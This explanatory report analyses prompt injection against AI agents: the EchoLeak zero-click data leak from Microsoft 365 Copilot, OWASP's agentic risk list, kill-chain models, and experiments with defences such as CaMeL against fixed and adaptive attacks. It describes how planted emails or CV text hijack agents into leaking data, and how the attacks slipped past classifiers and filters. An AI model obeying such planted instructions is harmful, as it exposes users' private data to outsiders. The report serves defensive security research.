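EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's email and other connected Microsoft services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

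The attack began much like the one on the mail assistant. An outsider sent a single email containing instructions, and Copilot read it alongside private material. The instructions led the model to put some of that material into a web address in its answer. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several of Microsoft's protections in turn, including a classifier meant to detect injected prompts in what the model read and a mechanism that removed links from what it wrote.

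Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, groups EchoLeak with a familiar type of attack in which private data leaks when the user clicks a Markdown link. EchoLeak was more serious because it needed no click. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the theft as automatic, which requires software that requests the address by itself, as a client does when it loads an image. Even a user who never followed suspicious links could not have intervened.

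Improper output handling fits this case best. Copilot didn't need a mail-sending tool to leak the data, so removing one would not have helped. The data left because other software acted on an address in Copilot's answer. OWASP had described a similar attack in 2023, in which a web page gets a summarising tool to send sensitive data to the attacker's server without any check on the output. The 2026 edition makes the connection clearer by naming clients that fetch links automatically.

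The exploit could also be classed as excessive agency. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers object that Copilot combined a stranger's message with internal information in one context, when an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. But reading both was part of Copilot's job, so neither its functions nor its permissions were clearly unnecessary. Its autonomy might have been excessive, since nobody approved the combination, but OWASP recommends approval for high-impact actions, and most people wouldn't consider answering a question high-impact.

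Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers had nothing to install. Its official description calls the flaw "AI command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. That identifies how the attack began and what it achieved, but not which protection Microsoft repaired. Blocking requests to unapproved servers would stop data from leaking this way, but the planted email could still distort the answer. Better detection of planted instructions would prevent both problems, but only for the emails it caught.

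The theft is also harder to detect by monitoring the agent's tool calls, because the data can leave when the client displays the model's final output, even if that output contains no calls ($C_t$ is empty). A log of tool calls might record that Copilot had read the email and the private material, but the disclosure itself would appear only in the client's network traffic.

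## What stages do the guides written for agents add?

Guides written for agents describe an attack in progress as well as application weaknesses such as improper output handling and excessive agency. OWASP's separate list of ten risks for agents includes several steps in an attack. Other researchers put the steps in order, from the planted text to the damage, but they disagree about where to divide them.

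### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. OWASP had already covered excessive agency but wanted to address agent security in more depth (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Apostol Vassilev, lead author of the NIST taxonomy, was one of the expert reviewers.

Some of the ten entries name a cause that lets an attack begin, some name a stage of the attack, and others name its consequence, so the list isn't a sequence of steps. The last column of this table is an interpretation, because OWASP doesn't label the entries this way.

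| Entry | What goes wrong | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do | Stage |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Stage |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access it has inherited | Cause, and a stage once the agent uses the access |
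| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone has tampered with an outside tool, prompt or agent | Cause |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Stage, and often the consequence |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text keeps affecting the agent's behaviour | Stage, and a cause of later attacks |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents act on forged messages from one another | Cause |
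| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through connected systems | Consequence |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | Stage |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent conceals its behaviour or acts on aims of its own | Consequence, or a cause with no attacker |

**Goal hijack** covers changes to an agent's objectives or decision path, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Snyk's *Agent goal hijack* says that traditional prompt injection alters a single output, whereas goal hijack redirects behaviour over several steps. By this distinction, a planted email that only falsifies the mail assistant's summary would be prompt injection, and one that makes the assistant search for private mail and forward it would be goal hijack. OWASP's own example, EchoLeak, cited by Sotiropoulos and colleagues,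 fits this distinction poorly because Copilot leaked data through a single answer.

**Tool misuse** begins when the agent acts. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues explain in *OWASP ASI02*, a guide from a company that sells controls for agents, that the agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. This entry can include a case that fitted neither output handling nor excessive agency, in which a planted message changes the recipient of a report that the user asked the assistant to send.

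The entry is also broader than its definition. The seven attack patterns that Bhavsar and colleagues attribute to OWASP include poisoned tool definitions and malicious tools with lookalike names. Both are ways to start an attack, and a lookalike tool isn't a legitimate tool. In one of their own examples, someone edits a hospital wiki so that an agent's summary doubles the recommended doses of opioids. They class this as both tool misuse and context poisoning, although no tool has changed anything outside the model.

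**Identity and privilege abuse** concerns whose access the agent uses. Auth0 describes an agent that borrows too much power or uses old credentials for actions it shouldn't be able to take. If the mail assistant forwards its own user's mail, it stays within its permissions, so tool misuse is the better category. If it runs on a shared service account and a planted message makes it open a colleague's mailbox, the account's excessive access is part of the problem.

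The distinction depends on whether one considers the agent's permissions or the requester's. Bhavsar and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as a new bank employee and asks an agent to copy the holdings of every very wealthy client into a shared table. They call this tool misuse because the agent is allowed to read the records and write to the table. But the attacker isn't entitled to the records, so this is a confused-deputy attack and could reasonably be classed as ASI03 too.

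**Unexpected code execution** has its own entry even though running code is often just another tool call. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes unsafe code generation, shell commands and deserialisation, in which a program turns stored data back into live objects. Code written by the model can do anything its environment permits, whereas an ordinary mail tool can only do what its developer built, whatever arguments the model supplies. If the mail assistant could run scripts to process attachments, an attacker could have it copy the mailbox even if the forwarding tool were removed. Isolating the code limits that damage.

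Classifying a real attack under the list takes judgement. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the GitHub MCP attack as an example of a supply-chain vulnerability, in which someone has poisoned a component. In the version that Invariant Labs demonstrated, no component was malicious or broken, so goal hijack followed by tool misuse describes the attack better.

### A component or an actor?

OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications mainly concerns a model used as a component, for instance to summarise a text. For a model that chooses tools and carries a task through several steps, OWASP refers developers to its separate agentic list. In the OWASP announcement of the 2026 edition, Steve Wilson describes a shift from models that generate content to agents that can act autonomously.

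In the mail assistant, the model is a component if the application fetches the inbox, gives it the text and displays the summary, because the model doesn't choose any actions. It becomes an actor once it can decide to call the forwarding tool.

Some designs are harder to classify. If the application automatically emails each summary to the user's team, the model chooses no action, but a planted message could still disclose private details by getting them into the summary. EchoLeak needed no mail-sending tool, which suggests that the model was a component rather than an agent, yet OWASP's leaders use it to illustrate goal hijack. The list for LLM applications also still includes excessive agency, which hardly applies to a model that can't act.

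Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* instead distinguishes the lists by repetition, associating the LLM list with risks at a single model call and the agentic list with systems that make such calls repeatedly. This distinction suits attacks through tool returns, where text from one round influences the next. It slightly understates the scope of the LLM list, since the 2025 entry on excessive agency already described agents that call a model repeatedly. A developer of the mail assistant would need both lists, because the same planted email can corrupt a displayed summary or trigger a forwarding call.

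### The four stages in AARM

AARM, the specification for software that checks actions before they run, has a simpler sequence. Errico divides a typical attack on an agent into four stages:

1. **Injection:** the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent will process.
2. **Hijacking:** the agent treats them as legitimate and changes its plans or goals.
3. **Execution:** the agent calls tools with parameters that the attacker controls, using legitimate credentials.
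4. **Impact:** the calls cause harm in outside systems.

The stages are divided here because of what a defender can observe. Errico considers the model's reasoning too opaque to check, but software can inspect a tool call because it is a structured request. AARM therefore intervenes between hijacking and execution, at the move from $C_t$ to $E_t$ in the agent loop. Errico presents the four stages as typical but gives no incident data to support them.

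The same check is meant to catch "intent drift", in which an agent strays from its task with no attacker involved. In Errico's example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent finds an email about a competitor's prices, searches for more about the competitor, and ends up reading confidential strategy documents. Each step seems reasonable given the one before, so the drift is visible only when compared with the original request.

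Errico calls the boundary before execution "the only reliable intervention point". A good argument for placing a control there is that it can work however the attacker deceived the model. For example, a rule against emailing outsiders after reading personal data would stop the mail assistant's forwarding call if the application had labelled the inbox as containing such data.

"Only" is too strong, because controls can also work earlier and later. Errico argues that injection and hijacking both occur inside the model's opaque reasoning, but a planted email passes through ordinary software before the model reads it. GitHub's lockdown mode works at that point by keeping text written by outsiders from reaching the model. A mail service can also refuse to send to outside recipients after the call leaves the agent. Errico similarly recommends that a company using a vendor's hosted agent put checks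 on the tools and services it controls if the vendor provides no way to check calls.

Reliability also depends on where developers put the check. Errico compares four positions, each with a different blind spot.

| Position of the check | What it can see | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | Tool calls and their arguments | It misses direct web requests and shell commands, and may not know what the user asked for |
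| Code inside the agent | The user's request and the full history | A call can bypass it through a route the developers didn't cover |
| Operating-system kernel | File and network operations | It can't recognise an email or tell whether the user wanted one |
| Hook in a vendor's hosted agent | Whatever the vendor exposes | The customer must trust the vendor to wait for a decision before acting |

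Some harm never appears as a suspicious call at this boundary. Errico acknowledges that AARM can't prevent malicious behaviour inside a tool, and only partly addresses leaks through logs or false data planted in the agent's environment. A check on tool calls could also miss a leak through the displayed answer, as in EchoLeak. Still, this boundary often seems to be the last point where the application can see the whole call and prevent an irreversible effect. That makes it a good place for a control, but the specification contains no test of how often such a control succeeds.

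### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a model of an intrusion as a series of steps, any of which a defender might interrupt. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to "promptware", their name for prompts that behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model. They divide an attack into seven stages and record which stages occurred in 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column shows how many of the 36 included each stage.

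| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile instructions enter the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions overcome the model's restrictions, as in a jailbreak | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt has the model find out what data and tools are available | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one round of inference | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the compromised application new instructions | 2 |
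| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves a harmful result, such as theft or fraud | 36 |

Brodt and colleagues divide attacks this way because they think the label "prompt injection" encourages developers to focus on filtering input. If hostile text gets through, a defender can still keep it out of memory, stop it from spreading or limit its effects. The order isn't strict, and attackers can skip or combine stages, although command and control requires persistence. Reconnaissance comes after entry, unlike in conventional kill chains, because attackers use the injected prompt to carry it out.

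Lateral movement is a separate stage that covers the self-spreading emails Greshake and colleagues described. In 2024, researchers demonstrated a worm of this kind, Morris II, against email assistants.

The evidence that attacks are becoming more elaborate is weaker than Brodt and colleagues suggest when they write that the number of stages has "increased steadily over time". By a count of the stages they mark, the average rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024, but only to 4.0 in 2025 and January 2026. Only three cases come from 2023, and Morris II reached five stages, still the maximum, in March 2024. They also chose prominent cases, so the trend partly reflects what researchers decided to demonstrate. They report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in their abstract but at least 15 in their introduction, and their table supports the higher figure.

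Some stages are also easy to reach. For example, an email counts as persistent if it stays in a mailbox where the assistant may retrieve it again. Counted this way, EchoLeak has four stages, although the attacker only had to send one email. Its "privilege escalation" was Copilot automatically mixing the email with internal data, which isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense.

Brodt and colleagues use "privilege" in an unusual sense, to mean what the model will do, whereas OWASP uses it to mean what the agent's identity and credentials allow. A mail assistant could therefore undergo privilege escalation in the kill chain without gaining access to any more mailboxes. An attack on it could also skip this stage, because forwarding mail is an ordinary request that the model may have no restriction against.

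Promptware excludes attacks that don't exploit the model through a prompt, such as malicious code in a working tool. AARM's stages don't fit these attacks well either, since there may be no injection or hijacking before the harm.

### Stages in the life of a system

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, return to the life of the system. They use eight stages:

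1. data collection;
2. pretraining;
3. post-training alignment;
4. model packaging and supply chain;
5. retrieval and memory;
6. prompting and inference;
7. tool and agent execution;
8. deployment and maintenance.

NIST groups attacks on a running system into one broad deployment stage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate retrieval, inference and tool execution, which all happen while the system runs and may repeat many times within a single task. Their list therefore combines stages in a system's life cycle with components of an application.

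The guides justify the stages as security boundaries as well as periods of time. The same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database. The right defence against "poisoning" likewise depends on whether an attacker has altered training data, a document collection or a tool description. For tool execution, the guides recommend narrow permissions, structured interfaces, human approval, isolation and logs of each transaction.

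They drew their evidence from published literature, starting with selected papers and following citations, then checked the results against the OWASP, MITRE and NIST classifications. For each paper, they recorded the lifecycle stage, security objective, attacker capability, attack mechanism and layer of defence. Their stated aim is to organise the field rather than cover it exhaustively, so the survey can show where known weaknesses belong but not how common each one is.

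The stages overlap when an agent reads outside data through a tool. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify hostile text in retrieved documents under retrieval and memory, but untrusted tool outputs under tool and agent execution. The mail assistant's inbox is a collection of documents that it reads through a tool, so the planted email could belong to either stage.

Two other guides don't divide an attack into ordered stages. The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the ecosystem in which agents interact, so one attack can cross several layers. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failure modes separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those that already affected other AI systems. Its safety category includes harm that occurs without an attacker, which a kill chain doesn't cover.

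### The mail assistant in each model

The table follows the attack from the planted email to the theft, then adds a version in which the email also spreads to one of the user's contacts.

| Step | OWASP's agentic list | AARM | Promptware kill chain | Lifecycle survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends the email | No separate entry | Injection | Initial access begins | An attacker capability, not a stage |
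| The assistant reads it | Context poisoning, on a broad reading | Injection | Initial access is complete; persistence if the email stays retrievable | Retrieval and memory, or tool and agent execution |
| The model writes a forwarding call | Goal hijack | Hijacking | Privilege escalation, but only if the model had to overcome a restriction | Prompting and inference |
| The application runs the call | Tool misuse | Execution | No separate stage | Tool and agent execution |
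| The attacker receives the mail | No separate entry | Impact | Actions on objective | A loss of confidentiality, not a stage |
| A contact's assistant reads a copy and obeys it | Cascading failures | A new injection and hijacking | Lateral movement | Tool and agent execution |

The frameworks differ most on attacks that stop early. If the application blocks the forwarding call, the attack falls under hijacking in AARM's stages and counts as a goal hijack without tool misuse in OWASP's list. The promptware kill chain has no stage for a language model that obeys a request it had no restriction against. Under this kill chain, a blocked attack can therefore look the same as one the language model ignored, because both stop at initial access, or at persistence if the email stays in the inbox.

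If the application sends the mail but it bounces, only AARM clearly separates the result from a successful theft, by classing it as execution without impact. But AARM's sequence fits poorly when a planted email only falsifies the summary. The user may act on the false summary and suffer harm, so the attack can go from hijacking to impact without a harmful tool call in between.

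## Is an attack through a tool an attack on the model or on the application?

When a mail assistant forwards private mail to a stranger, two things have gone wrong. The model wrote a tool call because of text it was only supposed to summarise, and the application ran that call with the user's access. Security specialists disagree about whether the vulnerability is in the model, the application or the combination of the two. The answer affects who should fix it and how much protection the fix can be expected to provide.

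### The case for blaming the model

The argument that the flaw is in the model has three premises:

1. A component that reads untrusted material should never treat that material as commands.
2. Language models can't reliably meet this requirement in any application, because they process instructions and data as one sequence of text.
3. The planted email would have no effect on a model that did meet it.

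*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, defends the second premise in detail. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the popular comparison with SQL injection misleads developers about how to prevent prompt injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database distinguishes commands from values, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can filter suspicious text, mark which parts are data, or train the model to prefer genuine instructions, but all these methods try to add a distinction that language models lack.

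David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, but only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Developers who expect a similar fix for prompt injection may build their applications as if one were coming. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo made much the same argument to ReversingLabs, saying that every mitigation "lowers probability without reaching zero".

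Laboratories that train models to resist injection also think the model needs fixing, but they are more hopeful that it can be fixed. In 2024, for example, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to give priority to messages from more privileged sources. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes a newer approach that assigns every token of a tool return to an untrusted channel and uses learned gates on the model's attention. If a method like this became reliable enough, the second premise, which describes current models, would no longer be true. Nobody has proved that it must hold for all future models.

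The first premise is easier to challenge. A model that reads only its user's words and writes only to that user's screen has the same weakness, but no third party can exploit it, so it is not obviously a vulnerability. The requirement to keep data separate from commands comes from the application, which gives the model text written by strangers.

### The case for blaming the application

OWASP (2026) places most of the responsibility on the application. Its latest list for LLM applications, as quoted by Invicti, advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

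One argument for treating an attack through a tool as an attack on the application is that developers know outsiders can manipulate language models, and they decide which tools and credentials to connect. In an attack that forwards private mail, for example, the mail leaves only because the application runs the forwarding call. On this argument, a developer who gives a model that authority without adding a check has created the vulnerability.

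David C's diagnosis concerns the model, but the practical advice is close to OWASP's. This is consistent, because if nobody can repair the model, developers can only change the system around it. David C advises them to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can call, and to constrain the model's actions with deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules that don't rely on a language model. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a mail assistant that had read a stranger's message would lose its forwarding tool, because the stranger has no right to forward the user's mail.

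Some applications, such as an assistant that replies to strangers' email, need that authority. The developer could decline to build such an assistant, and David C accepts that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. But if an application's only fault is that it contains a language model, blaming the application is hard to distinguish from blaming the model.

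### The case for blaming the combination

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase covers both the model's design, which makes it confusable, and the application, which makes it a deputy. He and colleagues similarly argue that security fails when an agent acts on untrusted text, not merely when suspicious text appears, and they judge each tool call by what caused it.

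A small formula makes the argument clearer. Let $h$ be the probability that the planted text leads the model to write the harmful call, and let $g$ be the probability that the application runs the call once the model has written it. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$S = h \times g.$$

If either factor is zero, so is $S$. When $h = g = 1$, fixing either the model or the application alone prevents all of the harm. The harm therefore can't be divided into a share from the model and a share from the application, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

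This account is probably the most accurate of the three, but it can be the least useful. Most security failures depend on a combination of conditions, so always attributing them to the combination doesn't help anyone decide what to change.

### A test by intervention

One way to get a more specific answer is to change one part at a time. Keep the application, the user's task, the planted text and the definition of success the same, and replace the model. Then put the original model back and change the application. If $S(m,a)$ is the attack success rate with model $m$ in application $a$, the two effects are

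$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = S(m,a) - S(m',a), \qquad \Delta_{\text{app}} = S(m,a) - S(m,a').$$

A large difference means a change there would have prevented the attack. The test must also record how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because an application that refused every tool call would stop the forwarding attack but be useless.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, made both kinds of change in one experiment. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack, so that one agent delegates tasks to several specialised ones. They ran 949 cases with planted instructions on each of five models. In one condition the agents ran normally, and in another each was placed inside CaMeL, a defence that reorganises the application around the model. The table shows how often the agents carried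 out the attacker's task.

| Model | Ordinary application | Application with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 in the ordinary application lowers the success rate by 36.1 percentage points. Keeping GPT-4.1 and adding CaMeL lowers it by 35.6 points. The two reductions add up to 71.7 points, about twice the original rate, so they can't be the model's and the application's shares of responsibility. This follows from the formula for $S$, since either change alone brings the product close to zero.

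The answer also depends on which model is tested. With GPT-5.5, adding CaMeL appears to achieve nothing, because no attack succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this zero success rate may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and they cite large-scale tests in which attackers had some success against every leading model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may have had a low attack success rate because it was often unable to complete the attacker's task. It completed only 28% of the users' tasks when there was no attack.

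### Changing only the model

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.5 changes the model's general ability as well as its resistance to injection, so further training of a single model is a cleaner intervention. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports results for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Fine-tuning reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.2% to 0.9%, and a further round of preference training reduced it to zero. The share of users' tasks completed under attack rose from 25% for the original model to 28% for the fully trained one. However, the original attack success rate was so low that there was little room for improvement.

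He and colleagues tested a larger model, Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injected instructions. When the planted text was disguised as an important message from the user, the training lowered the attack success rate from 22.1% to 0.8%. The model also completed 78% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% before training. He and colleagues attribute this gain largely to better-formatted tool calls, since the original model often made small syntax errors. On Llama 3 8B, two earlier training methods reduced successful attacks to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 35% to 18% with one method and to 24% with the other.

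These results support the first position, because nearly all the attacks stopped working even though the application stayed the same. The protection is much weaker when the attacker can adapt. He and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, and it succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 25% of them.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Willison cites in support of Meta's rule, reports that attackers bypassed 12 published defences by repeatedly revising their text. The attackers included automated search programs and more than 500 people in an online contest. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. For Meta SecAlign, one of the 12, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with revised ones, much higher than the rate He and colleagues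 found with a different attack program and a smaller set of cases.

These results are evidence against relying on training, but several of the failed defences belonged to the application. Some placed a detector in front of the model, and one ran the model a second time with a different request to see whether it would write the same tool calls. All 12 defences relied on a model or a classifier to respond correctly to hostile text, and none worked by fixing in advance which actions the agent could take. Nasr and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement anywhere in the system, but little evidence about defences that restrict actions.

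Their results also expose a weakness in the intervention test. Keeping the planted text fixed can flatter any change that the text wasn't written to overcome. A fairer test keeps the attacker's effort fixed and lets the text vary:

$$S_B(m,a) = \max_{x \in X_B} S(m,a,x),$$

where $X_B$ is the set of texts that the attacker can try within a budget $B$.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that approximates this. A language model rewrites the planted text several times, using only each version's success rate as feedback. Five of the ten defences tested kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against the adapted attacks. PIGuard, a classifier, blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded against it.

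Ma and colleagues also found that the wording of the user's request can change whether an attack succeeds, even when the model and the application stay the same. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let what the agent found determine the action, as in "deal with this email", than when the user named the action. Ma and colleagues point out that people typically leave the details to agents, so the riskier kind of request is also the more natural one.

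### Changing only the application

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed CaMeL in 2025. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It develops an earlier idea of Willison's, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. A task goes through four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
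2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result as a variable.
3. If the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, such as by summarising it, a second model reads the text and returns a value. This "quarantined" model can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a security policy uses the tags to allow or deny the call.

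For a request to summarise the inbox, the program would read the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and display the result. The attacker's message reaches only the quarantined model, and the program contains no forwarding step. In the notation for the agent loop, an ordinary agent chooses each action from the full history $H_t$, which includes tool returns. CaMeL's plan $P$ depends only on the user's task and the tool descriptions:

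$$P \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T_u, D).$$

Tool returns can supply values to this plan and determine which of its existing branches to follow, but they can't add a new call.

If the user asks the assistant to send a report, the plan contains a sending step, and an attacker might try to change the recipient. The tags are meant to prevent this by letting the policy block private material from being sent to anyone who isn't among the material's permitted readers. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched these policies off, so their results show only how well CaMeL protects the choice of actions.

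CaMeL is a fairly clean test of the application because it doesn't change the model's weights. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it for companies that can't retrain the models they use. He et al. compared agents with and without it on AgentDojo. The success rates and the completion rates under attack are averages over four fixed attacks, while the time and text figures come from one of them.

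| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| User tasks completed, no attack | 57.6% | 38.0% | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 42.7% | 42.5% | 47.7% | 39.3% |
| Average time per task | 11 seconds | 165 seconds | 14 seconds | 105 seconds |
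| Input tokens per task | 11,900 | 126,600 | 22,800 | 89,700 |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but agents using it completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks than undefended agents. The gap was smaller under attack, and with Gemini it almost disappeared because the attacks also disrupted the undefended agent's work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another test on AgentDojo, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL and that version completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

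Estimates of the extra computation vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a little under three times the usual number of tokens for the median task with GPT-4o, whereas He and colleagues report an average of more than ten times the usual input for Gemini. The models differ, and a few very long runs can raise an average without affecting the median. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to its long programs, retries after errors, and extra calls to the quarantined model.

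Tasks fail partly because CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's planner has to know the format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added the format of every return to the tool descriptions. On a second benchmark of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL still reduced completion by an average of 22 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13 points. A better model can thus make a safer application more practical, even where stopping the attack doesn't require a better model.

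CaMeL's protection also has a gap at tool registration. Its planner treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description from a hostile MCP server could influence the plan directly, even if tool returns are kept away from the planner.

### Secure agents in an insecure system

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues all had the same cause. The researchers demonstrated it with three agents, each running GPT-5.2 inside CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent notifications. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

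The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text correctly, as data that their planners never saw. The coordinator's program then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as the user's instruction, so its planner read the planted text and added an email to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

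They also prove that in any system of two or more agents that call one another as tools, if at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user requests will let that data alter the system's plan, even if each agent is secure by itself. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary sequences of tool calls. Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. With this change, none of the 4,745 attacks across the five models succeeded.

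This is good evidence that a system can be vulnerable even when every agent in it meets its own security requirement, as one would expect from the third position. Someone who blames the application could reply that connecting the agents is part of building the application, and that the fix also changed the application. Both descriptions fit the facts. The more useful lesson for developers is that testing each agent separately isn't enough.

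### Hard cases

A working tool can contain malicious code. If the mail-reading tool secretly copies every message to an attacker, changing the model has no effect, because the model never reads the tool's code. CaMeL wouldn't help either, since its interpreter controls when a tool runs but not what the tool's code does with the mail. Removing the tool or cutting off its network access would stop the theft. By the test, this is clearly an attack on the agent's application, not its model. The application includes the tools that its developer or user chose to install.

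Separating data from instructions doesn't help when a tool returns a false fact, such as a directory entry that gives an attacker's address for a supplier. CaMeL's plan would look up the address and use it, as the user wanted. A policy might catch the error if it had an independent list of permitted readers, but not if it relied on the same directory. The most direct remedy is to correct the directory, which may belong to neither the model's developer nor the application's. If the model itself invents the false fact, however, a more accurate model would prevent the mistake. Invicti imagines, for example, a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent security flaw and files an urgent ticket, on which an engineer spends three hours.

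David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it. The injection changes only the model's assessment and needs no tool call, so restricting tools doesn't help. The defence proposed by He and colleagues explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope. CaMeL's quarantined model would read the hidden text and could return a false assessment without any change to the plan. The application could remove hidden text or have a recruiter read the CV, but a well-disguised instruction in visible text might survive the first measure, and the second loses much of the time the system was supposed to save. A more resistant model would address the problem directly, so the test points mainly to the model in this case.

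A user can also attack the operator, for example by persuading a shop's agent to issue a refund that the shop's rules forbid. Nasr and colleagues call an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the designer's intentions, and a prompt injection when an outsider works against the user's. CaMeL is designed for prompt injection. It trusts the user's request, so its planner could include the forbidden refund. It would work better to change the application so that the payment system checks every refund against the order. Training the model to put the shop's instructions ahead of the customer's might also work. As with the forwarding attack, a change to either the application or the model could prevent this attack, but a defence that stops one of the two attacks won't necessarily stop the other.

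### Dividing responsibility

The test gives no single answer when both changes work, as they did for GPT-4.1, or when neither does. Neither works for the to-do list that a stranger can edit. A better model or a stricter application could block the stranger's items only by refusing part of what the user asked for, so the useful change is to the request.

It can also be unclear whether the model or the application has changed. CaMeL leaves the model's weights alone but gives the model a different job, and the application's defences include a quarantined language model. A model with a separate channel for untrusted tokens would need other software to label the tokens that came from a tool. When a company supplies the model and runs the tools on its own servers, an outside developer may be unable to test the two separately.

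Responsibility is easier to divide than fault because the shares don't have to add up to 100%. It can depend on what each party knew and could have changed. A laboratory can train its model and test it against adaptive attackers, but it can't know which mailboxes a customer will connect. The application's developer can restrict the agent's access and require approval, but usually can't retrain the model. A tool's supplier is responsible for its code and describing it honestly. David C adds that an organisation's risk owners need to understand that some risk will remain and no product can remove it completely.

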